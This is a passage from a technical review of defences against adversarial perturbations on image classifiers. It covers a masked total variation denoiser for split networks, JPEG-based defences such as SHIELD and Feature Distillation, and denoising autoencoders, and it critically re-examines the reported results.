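Zhang and colleagues must compute the mask from the received picture, which the attacker has already altered. A size attack works by making the head's output improbable, but the denoiser uses low probability to recognise objects. So the more the attack succeeds in part of the background, the less the denoiser smooths that part.

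In the earlier example of a plain stretch of sky, the perturbation lowered the probability of a value from 0.988 to 0.006, which would make the denoiser's steps there about 160 times smaller. On the textured object, the probability stays between 0.17 and 0.20. The denoiser would then smooth the object about 30 times as fast as the attacked sky, even though the mask is meant to spare the object.

This example follows a single value, but the head produces several at each position. An attack doesn't shift all of them, and interpolation blends each position with its neighbours. In the experiments, smoothing removed a lot of data from attacked images, so the mask cannot have blocked the smoothing altogether.

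The iteration may also have run long enough to overcome the small steps. In that case the attacker's influence on the mask would matter little, but the mask would also do little to spare the object. Comparing the result with those from the same denoiser with no mask and with a mask computed from the clean image would settle the question. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison, so we cannot tell how much of their result comes from the mask and how much from ordinary total variation denoising.

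### Data size and accuracy after denoising

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on a split ResNet-50 with the hyperprior, which needs 9.62 KB for an average clean image. All the images in this table carry a size attack:

| Budget ε | Size before | Size after | Size after, relative to clean | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12.35 KB | 8.76 KB | −8.9% | 73.26% | 70.82% |
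| 4/255 | 14.11 KB | 9.55 KB | −0.7% | 71.33% | 70.15% |
| 8/255 | 16.15 KB | 11.02 KB | +14.6% | 65.62% | 67.22% |
| 16/255 | 18.79 KB | 13.44 KB | +39.7% | 52.13% | 59.87% |

According to the paper's abstract, denoising reduces data size by about 9% compared with unperturbed data and lowers accuracy by about 2%. This holds only at a perturbation budget of 2/255. At 4/255 the reduction relative to clean images is under 1%, and at the two larger budgets the denoised images take up more data than clean ones. For those two budgets, the paper instead reports reductions relative to the attacked images, of 31.80% and 28.47%.

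Even the saving at 2/255 comes from comparing denoised attacked images with clean images that were not denoised. Denoising would shrink clean images too, since they also contain fine detail, but Zhang and colleagues do not report by how much. A device would have to denoise every image because it can't tell which ones carry an attack. The relevant comparison is therefore between denoised attacked images and denoised clean ones, where the attack would probably still add some data at 2/255.

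The 2% is the difference between accuracy on attacked images before denoising (73.26%) and after it (70.82%). Accuracy on clean images with the defence in place is also missing, although most of the pictures that a device sends will presumably be clean. An attack of size 2/255 does little harm to the labels, so judging by the result at that size, denoising seems likely to lower clean accuracy by two or three percentage points.

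The denoiser cuts the attacked images' data by 28% to 32% at every budget. At 2/255 the attack added 2.73 KB and the denoiser removed 3.59 KB, so it must have removed some of the picture's own detail along with the perturbation. At 16/255 the attack added 9.17 KB and the denoiser removed 5.35 KB, 58% as much. The denoiser seems to remove a roughly fixed share of the fine detail in an image, and it cannot distinguish the attacker's detail from the photograph's.

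Accuracy follows the same pattern. At small perturbation budgets, denoising lowers accuracy because losing real detail hurts more than removing the perturbation helps. At 8/255 denoising begins to raise accuracy, and at 16/255 it recovers almost eight points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on augmented data could make up for the losses at small budgets. They didn't test this, but Guo and colleagues' experience with retraining makes it plausible. A split network might be easier to adapt than an ordinary one, because its owner has to train a new head anyway.

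The denoiser also restores some of the variation in data size. At 4/255, it raises the reported spread around the average from 0.38 KB to 1.07 KB, compared with 1.70 KB for clean images. If this is the spread between images, simple pictures again take fewer bits than complicated ones.

### Two attacks meant to get around the denoiser

Zhang and colleagues also tested two attacks that they designed specifically against this defence, both at ε = 4/255. The low-frequency attack is designed to avoid fine detail, which is mainly what total variation denoising removes. At each step the attacker converts the gradient into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform (the transform that JPEG uses), deletes the high ones, converts the rest back and takes a normal PGD step. The regional attack is meant to put the extra bits on the object, where the denoiser changes the image least. It multiplies the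 loss by 1 − P(z), which is large where the entropy model assigns the output a low probability.

| Attack | Size before | Size after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size attack | 14.11 KB | 9.55 KB | 71.33% | 70.15% |
| Low-frequency attack | 14.11 KB | 9.56 KB | 71.38% | 70.17% |
| Regional attack | 14.05 KB | 9.50 KB | 71.63% | 70.22% |

The defence reduces the data size by about 32% for both attacks, from 14.11 to 9.56 for one and from 14.05 to 9.50 for the other. The text of the paper gives the reductions as 67.75% and 67.62%, but these are the percentages of the data size that remain.

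The adaptive attacks in the table seem to have hardly differed from the ordinary one, so they may not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the defence is resilient to adaptive attacks. An attack that really used only low frequencies should have added fewer bits in the first place, because the entropy model is so sensitive to high frequencies. It should also have lost less to the denoiser, which barely affects gradual changes in brightness. Instead, the low-frequency attack matched the ordinary one to within 0.01 KB both times.

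A likely cause is that the attacker here filters the gradient before PGD takes its signs. With a limit on the largest change to any pixel, PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, so a gradient that falls smoothly from 0.3 through 0.1 to −0.1 and −0.3 becomes +1, +1, −1, −1. The sharp jump in the middle brings back high frequencies. The cut-off between high and low frequencies, which the paper doesn't state, may also have been too high for the filter to change much.

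Taking the sign of the gradient also undermines the regional attack. A small weight on the background shrinks the gradient there but leaves most of the signs unchanged, so a background pixel far from the object still moves by a full step, as in the ordinary attack. The weights can make a difference mainly near the object's border, where one pixel affects the bits of both regions.

Neither attack runs the denoiser while computing the perturbation. An attacker who knows the defence could denoise the image at every PGD step, measure the bits of the result and look for a perturbation that still increases the bit count after smoothing. The denoiser does little to prevent this because it is deterministic and, although its sign functions have no useful gradient, the rest of each step passes gradients straight through. An attacker who holds the mask fixed can compute the gradient at the denoised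 image and apply it to the received one. This approximation is crude, and nobody seems to have tried it on this defence, so how much data such an attack would add is unknown.

Lu and colleagues warn that defences that clean a codec's input can lose much of their effect against adaptive perturbations. Liang and colleagues make the same point about fixed input transformations, since an attacker can build them into the attack. The results at 4/255 give good reason to think that the denoiser works against attackers who ignore it, but they are weak evidence about attackers who take it into account.

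### No test against accuracy attacks

The published results for the denoiser cover only size attacks, and the code in the repository is consistent with this. Its defence script offers the ordinary size attack, the low-frequency attack and the regional attack. A separate script runs accuracy attacks but has no option to turn on the defence.

There is little reason to expect masked denoising to protect the labels much. An accuracy attack has to change the classifier's response to the object, and the mask is meant to keep the denoiser away from the object. If the mask works, the part of the perturbation that matters most for the label survives. Running the iteration long enough to smooth the object too may remove some of that perturbation, but it would also remove real detail.

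The perturbations at 8/255 and 16/255 were designed to add bits, and they damage the labels only as a side effect. Removing that damage is much easier than undoing a perturbation computed to change the label, so the gains in accuracy don't show whether denoising would work against that kind of attack.

### Other ways to find the object

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that also leaves the object mostly alone but defends against accuracy attacks. The method replaces about a hundred randomly chosen pixels with others from a small window around each. Classifiers tolerate this damage well, but it may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. A wavelet denoiser then smooths the result by splitting the image into components of different scales and shrinking the weak ones.

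Prakash and colleagues find the object with a class activation map, which uses the last layers of the classifier to mark the regions that support a particular label. They rejected saliency maps because these are based on where people look, which isn't always at the labeled object. The higher the map's value at a pixel, the less likely the method is to replace that pixel.

This map also comes from the attacked image, and the attack has usually changed the top label. Prakash and colleagues therefore averaged the maps of the five most probable labels, with weights of ½, ¼ and so on. The attacks they studied tended to leave the other likely labels in place, and in 38% of cases the new top label had been the second most probable for the clean image. For example, the label might change from African elephant to Indian elephant, but the maps for both would highlight the same part of the image. Zhang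 and colleagues' mask has no such safeguard. However, a class activation map requires the whole classifier, most of which is on the server in a split network.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues measured how much their map contributes. They tested four attacks designed without regard to the defence and recorded the share of successfully attacked images that regained their correct label. Random replacement alone restored 73.5% to 93.1%, depending on the attack. Adding the map changed the results only modestly, by between −0.3 and +3.2 percentage points, or about 1.5 on average, and the wavelet denoiser added another 2.6.

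They also compared several denoisers for the final step. Averaged over six attacks, total variation minimisation had the lowest accuracy of the five methods, 77.3%, compared with 87.5% for wavelets. The comparison is no evidence that Zhang and colleagues picked the best smoother for keeping accuracy high. Total variation could still be a good choice for reducing bits, because the number of bits follows it so closely.

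Athalye and Carlini (2018) soon broke Pixel Deflection in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked it with full knowledge of the method, using a differentiable approximation of the pixel replacement to compute gradients. At ε = 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and attacks aimed at a wrong label chosen in advance succeeded 97% of the time. They argue that security against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is of little use, because any serious attacker would consider that there might be one.

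More recent work on accuracy attacks uses the mask the other way round, to choose where to clean most thoroughly. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which adds random noise to drown out the perturbation and then removes the noise with a trained network. Strong noise across the whole image destroys too much of the picture, while weak noise leaves too much of the perturbation. The method therefore adds strong noise where activations from every block of the classifier show high values, and weak noise elsewhere.

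On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, this gave 74.5% clean accuracy and 60.1% robust accuracy. The attacker knew the defence and approximated gradients through it, but the test used only 20 attack steps and 512 images. An earlier method that used the same amount of noise everywhere reached 48.2% robust accuracy at its best setting.

The two masks clean opposite regions because they defend against different attacks. A defence against size attacks should clean the background, where bits are easiest to add, while a defence against accuracy attacks should clean the object, because the label depends on it. Neither mask alone can protect a device that faces both attacks.

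It is also hard to tell an important region from an attacked one. In the entropy model's map, a region may take many bits either because it shows a dog or because someone has perturbed it. *RECLAIM* (2026), a defence for robots, deals with a similar difficulty. It looks for adversarial patches, small areas of a scene that an attacker has designed to capture the attention of the robot's model, but useful objects attract attention too. The method therefore tries several edits on a suspicious region and compares how they change the predicted action and the model's attention to the rest of the scene. Zhang and colleagues' denoiser includes no comparable check.

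No direct successor to their denoiser seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The refinement by Liang and colleagues comes closest, although it protects full image codecs. Its objective, like that of total variation denoising, has one term that keeps the result close to the received image and another that penalizes complexity. It measures complexity by the codec's own estimate of the bits it will use, for which total variation is only a proxy, and it needs no mask.

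Liang and colleagues found that such attacks are much easier to undo than to build. In their main example, the attacker needed hundreds of small steps, but one or two large steps in the opposite direction undid most of the change to the picture.

They also ran the tests missing for the total variation denoiser, using attackers who optimised through the defence and attacks on a classifier that works on the decoded picture. At ε = 8/255, one step of refinement raised that classifier's accuracy from 0.4% to 28.1%. A split network could not use the method as it stands, because the refinement compares the received picture with the codec's reconstruction of it, and a split network never reconstructs the picture.

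## JPEG quantisation as a noise filter

JPEG converts an image to frequencies and rounds their coefficients, which removes fine detail, as total variation denoising also does. It is fast, and almost every computer already has the software. Between 2016 and 2021, several groups tested whether the rounding removes accuracy attacks, first with ordinary JPEG and later with versions redesigned for classifiers.

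### From pixels to rounded coefficients

A JPEG encoder first converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. People see differences in brightness more sharply than differences in colour, so the encoder usually stores the colour values at a lower resolution. It then splits the brightness image and the two colour images into blocks of 8 by 8 values and shifts the values so they centre on zero.

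The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns. The amount of each pattern is a coefficient:

$$c(u,v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,k(u)\,k(v) \sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} s(i,j)\, \cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\, \cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here s(i,j) is the value at position (i,j) in the block, and u and v run from 0 to 7 and give the pattern's frequency in each direction. The factor k is 1/√2 when the frequency is 0, and 1 otherwise. The coefficient c(0,0) is eight times the block's average value. Coefficients with large u or v describe fine detail, and in a photograph most of these are close to zero because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

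The transform loses no information. The main loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by its step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The 64 step sizes form the quantisation table. The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and reverses the transform.

After quantisation, the encoder packs the resulting whole numbers into bits without further loss. It reads them in a zigzag from low to high frequencies, so the many high-frequency zeros form long runs, which take few bits to store.

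### Rounding erases some changes and enlarges others

Take a coefficient of 37 and a step size of 16. An attacker who perturbs the image may change the coefficient slightly:

| Coefficient | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (clean) | 2.31 | 2 | 32 |
| 39 (perturbed by 2) | 2.44 | 2 | 32 |
| 41 (perturbed by 4) | 2.56 | 3 | 48 |

JPEG quantisation erases some perturbations and enlarges others, because it rounds each DCT coefficient to a multiple of a step size. With a step size of 16, a coefficient of 37 decodes to 32. A perturbation that raises it to 39 vanishes, because 39 also decodes to 32. A perturbation that raises it to 41 crosses the rounding boundary at 40, so the coefficient decodes to 48 and a change of 4 becomes a change of 16.

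If coefficients were spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the changes that rounding removes and the changes it enlarges would cancel on average. With a quantisation step of 16, a change of 4 would become 16 one time in four and vanish otherwise, so the average change would still be 4. The average squared change, however, would rise from 16 to 64. Rounding also never reverses a change, so any change that survives keeps the direction the attacker chose.

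JPEG can filter out adversarial noise because most fine-detail coefficients in real images cluster near 0. With a quantisation step of 16, every coefficient between −8 and 8 decodes to 0. If an attacker raises a fine-detail coefficient from 1 to 5, it still decodes to 0, as do most others like it. The filter works best where the clean image has little detail and the steps are large. It is much less effective at low frequencies, where coefficients vary widely and the steps are small.

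Suppose an FGSM attack at ε = 4/255 moves every brightness value in a block up or down by 4. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so the root-mean-square change to the 64 coefficients is also 4, which makes the table's last row a typical case at this budget. An attacker can also choose which coefficients to change. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photographs from deepfake software, moves its perturbations into the low and middle frequencies that JPEG preserves.

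### What the quality setting changes

The International Telecommunication Union's JPEG standard (ITU, 1992) includes two quantisation tables, one for brightness and one for colour, only as examples. Both come from experiments on what viewers notice. According to the standard, halving the quantisation steps in these tables usually gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the original.

The quality setting, a number from 1 to 100, scales the whole table. The code of Wuffs (2025), an open-source library, follows the rule used by the common JPEG program libjpeg. For a quality Q of 50 or more, it multiplies every step by (200 − 2Q)/100. Below 50 it multiplies by 50/Q. It then rounds the steps and keeps them between 1 and 255. For the brightness table this gives:

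| Quality | Step for the block average | Smallest step | Step for the highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 75 | 8 | 5 | 50 |
| 50 | 16 | 10 | 99 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 | 248 |

Quality 75, the default in both programs, halves the step sizes in the sample table, so according to the standard it causes little visible change. The perturbation typically changes a coefficient by 4, which is small compared with the step of 50 at the highest frequency but is half the step for the block average. Lowering the quality removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the picture.

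### The first tests

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 on OverFeat, an early network for classifying ImageNet photographs. They used a black-box attack, computing FGSM perturbations against the network alone.

| Budget ε | Accuracy without JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58% | – |
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

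At the smallest perturbation budget, JPEG recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points of accuracy that the attack had removed. At a budget of 10/255, it recovered 8 of 49. The table does not include accuracy on clean images after JPEG compression, but compression alone lowered the network's average confidence in its original label.

Dziugaite and colleagues also ran a control experiment at 1/255. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them back to the attacked image. Accuracy fell to 7%, compared with 23% with no defence. JPEG's benefit therefore depends on where it changes the image. The researchers did not know why JPEG helped, and suggested examining the cosine transform of adversarial images.

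Their setting became a common basis for comparison. *DRIFT* (2025) compares a new defence with JPEG at qualities 75 and 50, and *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses quality 75.

### Retraining on compressed images and voting

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) retrained the classifier on compressed images so that it could handle the artefacts of strong compression. They called this "vaccinating" the network. They produced nine networks, one for each JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10, and started each from the previous network's weights, which made retraining faster.

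To classify an image, they compressed it at all nine qualities and showed every version to every network. The label with the most of the 81 votes won. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on German traffic signs. The attacker had full access to the original network but computed the perturbations without the compression or the retrained networks:

| Images and attack | Original network | 81-vote ensemble |
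|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at about 5/255 | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, no attack | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM at about 20/255 | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

DeepFool was the easier attack to undo. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression removed most of its effect even at quality 100, where the quantisation steps are all 1. Das and colleagues suggested that DeepFool changes mainly colour, which JPEG stores at lower resolution even at its highest quality. A simpler explanation is that DeepFool moves an image only just across the nearest decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can move it back.

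More compression helped only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, the attacks became more successful again at low quality settings, probably because JPEG's 8×8-pixel blocks are large in a 32×32 image. The effect was weaker for the traffic signs, which Das and colleagues scaled to 48×48.

Das and colleagues expected that an attacker might obtain or recreate the retrained networks, so they also attacked each network individually. Most of the other networks kept their accuracy, which suggests that the ensemble's vote would still be correct if one network were compromised. But an attacker who knows about the ensemble has no reason to attack only one network, and Das and colleagues did not test a perturbation computed against all of them together. They proposed countering such an attacker by switching to a different combination of JPEG qualities, which helps only while the new combination remains secret.

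### A random quality for every block

A year later the same group replaced the 81 votes with four and made the compression random. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, chosen at random, so one block may lose nearly all its texture while the next keeps most of it. Four networks, each retrained at one of these qualities, then vote on the label. The random choice is meant to stop an attacker from predicting exactly what the compression will do.

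They tested SHIELD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with attacks computed against the original ResNet-v2 50 network:

| Attack | No defence | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 72.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepFool | 9.8% | 71.9% |
| Iterative FGSM, 4/255 | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 18.4% | 59.3% |

According to the abstract, the defences eliminate up to 98% of "gray-box" attacks and 94% of "black-box" attacks. Ordinary JPEG at a high quality setting achieved the 98%, and SHIELD achieved the 94% against DeepFool. Both percentages measure the share of lost accuracy that the defence recovered. In the "gray-box" tests, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know about the defence, and in the "black-box" tests the attacker also lacked the retrained weights. Both attackers are black-box under the definitions in *Keep It Real*.

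Mild JPEG compression on the unchanged network scored two to three points higher than SHIELD against the weaker perturbations of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. SHIELD did better against larger perturbations. It scored 59.3% against FGSM, compared with 55.8% for the best single JPEG setting, which also had lower clean accuracy.

It is doubtful that the randomness produced this gain. Das and colleagues also tested ensembles of eight retrained networks that compressed the whole image at fixed qualities:

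| Ensemble | Votes per image | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks, all eight qualities | 64 | 73.9% | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| Eight networks, each at its own quality | 8 | 73.5% | 59.9% | 49.4% |
| SHIELD | 4 | 72.1% | 59.3% | 48.6% |

The ensembles without randomness did slightly better throughout, but they also had more networks. Das and colleagues also tested the compression on two unchanged networks that the attacker had not used. Plain JPEG at its best setting beat random blocks in nine of ten comparisons. Retraining and voting seem to account for most of SHIELD's advantage over plain JPEG against attackers unaware of the defence.

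SHIELD's randomness was designed for an attacker who knows about the compression and could still be valuable there, but Das and colleagues did not test it against one. An attack through a differentiable version of JPEG already existed and, as Räber and colleagues note, bypassed the ordinary JPEG defence entirely. Das and colleagues thought it unclear whether this attack would work on SHIELD.

SHIELD's clearest advantage is speed. On a desktop computer, ordinary JPEG compressed all 50,000 images in 107 seconds at quality 80, or about 2 milliseconds each. SHIELD's randomised version of JPEG took 150 seconds. JPEG was at least 22 times as fast as total variation denoising and 14 times as fast as a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window. These times exclude the classifiers, and SHIELD runs four. A simpler version with three fixed JPEG quality settings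 and no retraining came 16th among more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition for defences.

### JPEG2000

JPEG's blocks leave visible edges at high compression, and these edges fall in the same places in every picture. JPEG2000, a later standard, uses a wavelet transform and needs no blocks. Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, expected JPEG2000 to remove perturbations with less damage to the picture than JPEG does.

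They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with FGSM and its iterative version, then compressed them and classified them with the Inception v3 network. As in the earlier tests, the attacks did not take the compression into account. To compare the codecs fairly, they adjusted each one until its output had a given peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels that is higher when two images are more alike. They also compressed the images as far as the software allowed. The results for one PSNR and for maximum compression were:

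| Compression | FGSM, 5/255 | FGSM, 10/255 | FGSM, 20/255 | Iterative FGSM, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| JPEG, 25 dB | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| JPEG2000, 25 dB | 57.7% | 43.6% | 33.7% | 42.9% |
| JPEG, maximum | 47.5% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 22.9% |
| JPEG2000, maximum | 63.4% | 52.3% | 42.8% | 51.1% |

JPEG2000 did better than JPEG in every comparison at maximum compression. But its files were about 5 KB, while JPEG could not go below 9 to 11.5 KB, so the two codecs were discarding different amounts of information. At equal PSNR, JPEG2000 was ahead in nine of sixteen comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie. Aydemir and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that JPEG does better at equal PSNR, and in their conclusion that JPEG2000 does better overall. The evidence for JPEG2000 is strongest at small perturbation budgets and high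 compression. They do not report accuracy on clean images, so it is unknown how much of it is lost when images are compressed this heavily.

The PSNR test also has a flaw that affects both codecs. Aydemir and colleagues measured PSNR against the attacked image, so a codec had to reproduce much of the perturbation to meet the target. If FGSM moves every pixel value by 20, the attacked image has a PSNR of only about 22 dB relative to the clean one. A codec that restored the clean image perfectly would therefore have missed all their targets, which ran from 23 to 31 dB. This helps explain why compression to 28 or 31 dB raised accuracy by less than two points at ε = 20/255. Aydemir and colleagues themselves suspected that the codecs were preserving adversarial noise to meet the target.

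### A quantisation table for classifiers

None of these defences changed the relative sizes of the quantisation steps in JPEG's table, which reflect what people see. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one behind *MALICE*, designed a new table for classifiers. They first made the measurement that Dziugaite and colleagues had suggested and found that FGSM perturbations were spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies.

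This seems to contradict SHIELD's explanation, in which JPEG works because perturbations sit at high frequencies, but the two accounts are partly compatible. A perturbation that is equally strong at all frequencies is larger relative to the picture at high frequencies, where the picture has little content, than at low ones. JPEG can remove the high-frequency part with little loss to the picture. The low-frequency part remains because the standard quantisation table has small steps at low frequencies.

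The design starts with a defensive step, which sets how large the steps must be to erase a perturbation. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, here in whole pixel units. The block average's coefficient is the sum of the 64 values divided by 8, so it can change by at most 64ε/8 = 8ε, and no other coefficient can change by more. A coefficient in the middle of its rounding interval stays there if the change is smaller than half the step size q. This gives

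$$\frac{q}{2} > 8\varepsilon, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 16\varepsilon$$

If an attack can change each pixel by up to 4/255, the quantisation step q must exceed 64 to erase the change in the worst case, where all 64 pixel changes in a block line up with one wave pattern. The standard table at quality 75 has a step of 8 for the block average. Smaller steps will still erase many ordinary changes.

However, the rule assumes that the coefficient starts in the middle of its interval. The coefficient of 37 in the earlier example started off-centre, so a change of 4 was enough to move it out of its interval. Liu and colleagues therefore propose two versions of the defence. The one-pass version quantises the image just before classification and does not solve this problem. The two-pass version also quantises the image in the camera, before the attacker can reach it. The camera would store 32 instead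 of 37, and the attacker's change of 4 would make it 36, which decodes to 32 again.

If every step exceeded 16ε, the two-pass version would in principle remove any perturbation within the budget, even from an attacker who knew everything about the defence. Rounding the decoded pixels adds small errors, so the steps would need to be slightly larger. The guarantee holds only if the attacker alters the image after the first pass. It does not cover a pattern stuck on a road sign or an uploaded file that never went through that pass.

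Large quantisation steps for every coefficient would damage the picture, so the design uses smaller steps for some coefficients to preserve accuracy. Liu and colleagues measure how widely each coefficient varies across clean images and assume that the classifier relies most on those that vary most. The 15 most variable coefficients get a step of 20, and the other 49 get a step of 30. These steps differ much less than those in the standard table, which range from 10 to 121. By the rule above, a step of 20 is guaranteed to remove the perturbation only for budgets below 1.25/255.

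They tested the defence on MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, against six attacks by someone who had the network but did not know about the defence:

| Defence | Average accuracy on attacked images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| Image quilting | 50.5% | 63.5% |
| Total variation with dropped pixels | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| Feature Distillation, one pass | 56% | 68.5% |
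| Feature Distillation, two passes | 91% | 68.5% |

Image quilting rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. It and the total variation method both come from Guo and colleagues.

The two-pass version appears to classify attacked images better than clean ones only because the two accuracies were measured on different images. Liu and colleagues attacked 100 images that the network had classified correctly, but measured clean accuracy on 1,000 images, including some it had misclassified. The 91% also depends on the camera having already quantised the image, a benefit the rival defences did not have.

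The one-pass version, which uses the new table without that help, clearly beat mild JPEG on average and lost only one point of clean accuracy. But changing the table did not solve the rounding problem, since this version correctly classified just 13% of images attacked with FGSM, compared with 33% for total variation and 48% for quilting.

Feature Distillation took about 0.16 seconds per image, and the total variation method of Guo and colleagues took 39 seconds. Much of that gap comes from their particular algorithm, since the simpler total variation denoiser in the SHIELD comparison took only about 0.05 seconds.

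Liu and colleagues also tested the one-pass version against a white-box attacker, who ran the real compression but ignored it when computing gradients. With the standard steps of 20 and 30, accuracy on attacked images was 10%. Tripling the steps raised it to 60%, while clean accuracy was 74%, compared with 78% without the defence. Ordinary JPEG at quality 10 did worse on both measures, with 45% on attacked images and 61% on clean ones. The test ran for 100 iterations, and Liu and colleagues give no perturbation budget. They did not try a white-box attack on the two-pass version, which has the stronger theoretical case.

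### A table from coefficient statistics, with noisy training

Feature Distillation uses only the variation of each coefficient in clean images. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) also covers the perturbations. Zhang and Gao computed the cosine transforms of 10,000 ImageNet images and of the perturbations that an attack added to them. For each frequency, they divided the standard deviation of the perturbation by that of the clean image. A high ratio means that the perturbation is large relative to the image at that frequency, so coarse rounding there should do more good than harm.

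They then split the 64 frequencies into a low group, which carries more of the picture, and a high group, which carries more of the perturbation. For the low group they used the rule of 16ε with a budget of about 1/255, which gives a step of 16. For the high group they searched over step sizes and 15 positions for the dividing line. Among the combinations that lowered accuracy on 1,000 clean images by less than one point, they kept the one with the highest accuracy on 200 attacked images. It used a step of 50 for the high group.

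Zhang and Gao also skipped JPEG's conversion to brightness and colour, and quantised red, green and blue directly. With quantisation steps above 20, this nearly doubled accuracy on images under an FGSM attack at about 2/255, and accuracy on clean images was also higher. They attribute the difference to the colour detail that the conversion discards. With their own quantisation table, accuracy dropped sharply when they put the conversion back.

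The other half of the method is training. Like Das and colleagues, they retrained the classifier at a series of quality levels, but they also added Gaussian noise, random and bell-shaped, to the compressed training images. The loss was

$$J' = \xi \, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\xi)\, J(\theta, x_q, y)$$

where x is the clean image, x_q is the compressed image with noise, y is the correct label and ξ is 0.9. Random noise stands in for adversarial perturbations and is much cheaper to make, because it needs no gradients. The final defence combines the predictions of five networks, the original and those retrained at qualities 90, 70, 50 and 30.

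Against an attacker who had the original ResNet-v2-50 network but knew nothing of the defence, Zhang and Gao report these accuracies:

| Defence | No attack | FGSM, 4/255 | Iterative FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 14.4% | 9.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 60.5% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| Feature Distillation | 59.5% | 30.5% | 53.3% |
| Total variation | 58.2% | 33.7% | 48.8% |
| New table, noisy training and five networks | 66.5% | 43.1% | 64.8% |

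The method beat the others by about ten points and slightly improved clean accuracy. It is unclear how much of this comes from the quantisation table, because the other defences only process the image, while this one also uses retrained networks and a vote. Feature Distillation lost six points of clean accuracy here, compared with one point in its own paper, which suggests that a table tuned on one network may not suit another.

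The method worked less consistently against perturbations computed on a different network, ResNet-v2-101. At 4/255 it raised accuracy against FGSM from 34.6% to 50.7%, but it did not help against TI-FGSM, an attack designed to carry over to unknown networks. Accuracy under TI-FGSM was 48.4% without the defence and 48.0% with it. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient before using it, so its perturbations probably contain more of the low frequencies that the table preserves.

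Zhang and Gao ran white-box tests on the Inception-v4 network, using the same kind of attack as Liu and colleagues but with 1,000 iterations. Accuracy was 1% with JPEG, 2% with Feature Distillation and 60% with the five-network method. They argue that the attacker would need to imitate five different compressions with one smooth function, which would be extremely difficult.

That argument is weak, because having five kinds of rounding instead of one would not stop the attack. The attack treats compression as if it left the image unchanged, which is roughly true at all five levels. An attacker could compute a gradient for each network in this way and add the five together. The ensemble may still provide some protection, because fooling five networks at once is harder than fooling one.

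## Denoisers and compressors trained from data

Total variation denoising and JPEG follow hand-designed rules, but a neural network can learn from examples how to clean an image. What it learns depends on its loss, which may measure the error in the pixels, the error in the classifier's response, or a combination of error and code length.

### Matching the clean picture

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it at full size. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and learns to output the undamaged one. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, trained one on clean and adversarial images with the mean squared error:

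$$\min_{p,q}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\bar{x}_i - q(p(x))_i\right)^2$$

Here x is the received image, x̄ is its clean version, p is the encoder, q is the decoder and n is the number of pixel values.

The usual arrangement puts the whole autoencoder in front of the classifier. Mahfuz and colleagues also tried a "hidden layer defense", which drops the decoder after training and classifies the encoder's output directly. For CIFAR-10 images, the encoder turns 3,072 pixel values into 768 numbers. An upsampling layer enlarges these to the classifier's input size, and only the classifier's first layer needs retraining. A third version, the cascade, runs the full denoising autoencoder and then the encoder of a second autoencoder trained only on clean images.

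The hidden layer defence looks much like a split network with the encoder as the head. But its training doesn't round the 768 numbers or count bits, so "compression" here means fewer numbers, not necessarily a shorter bit stream.

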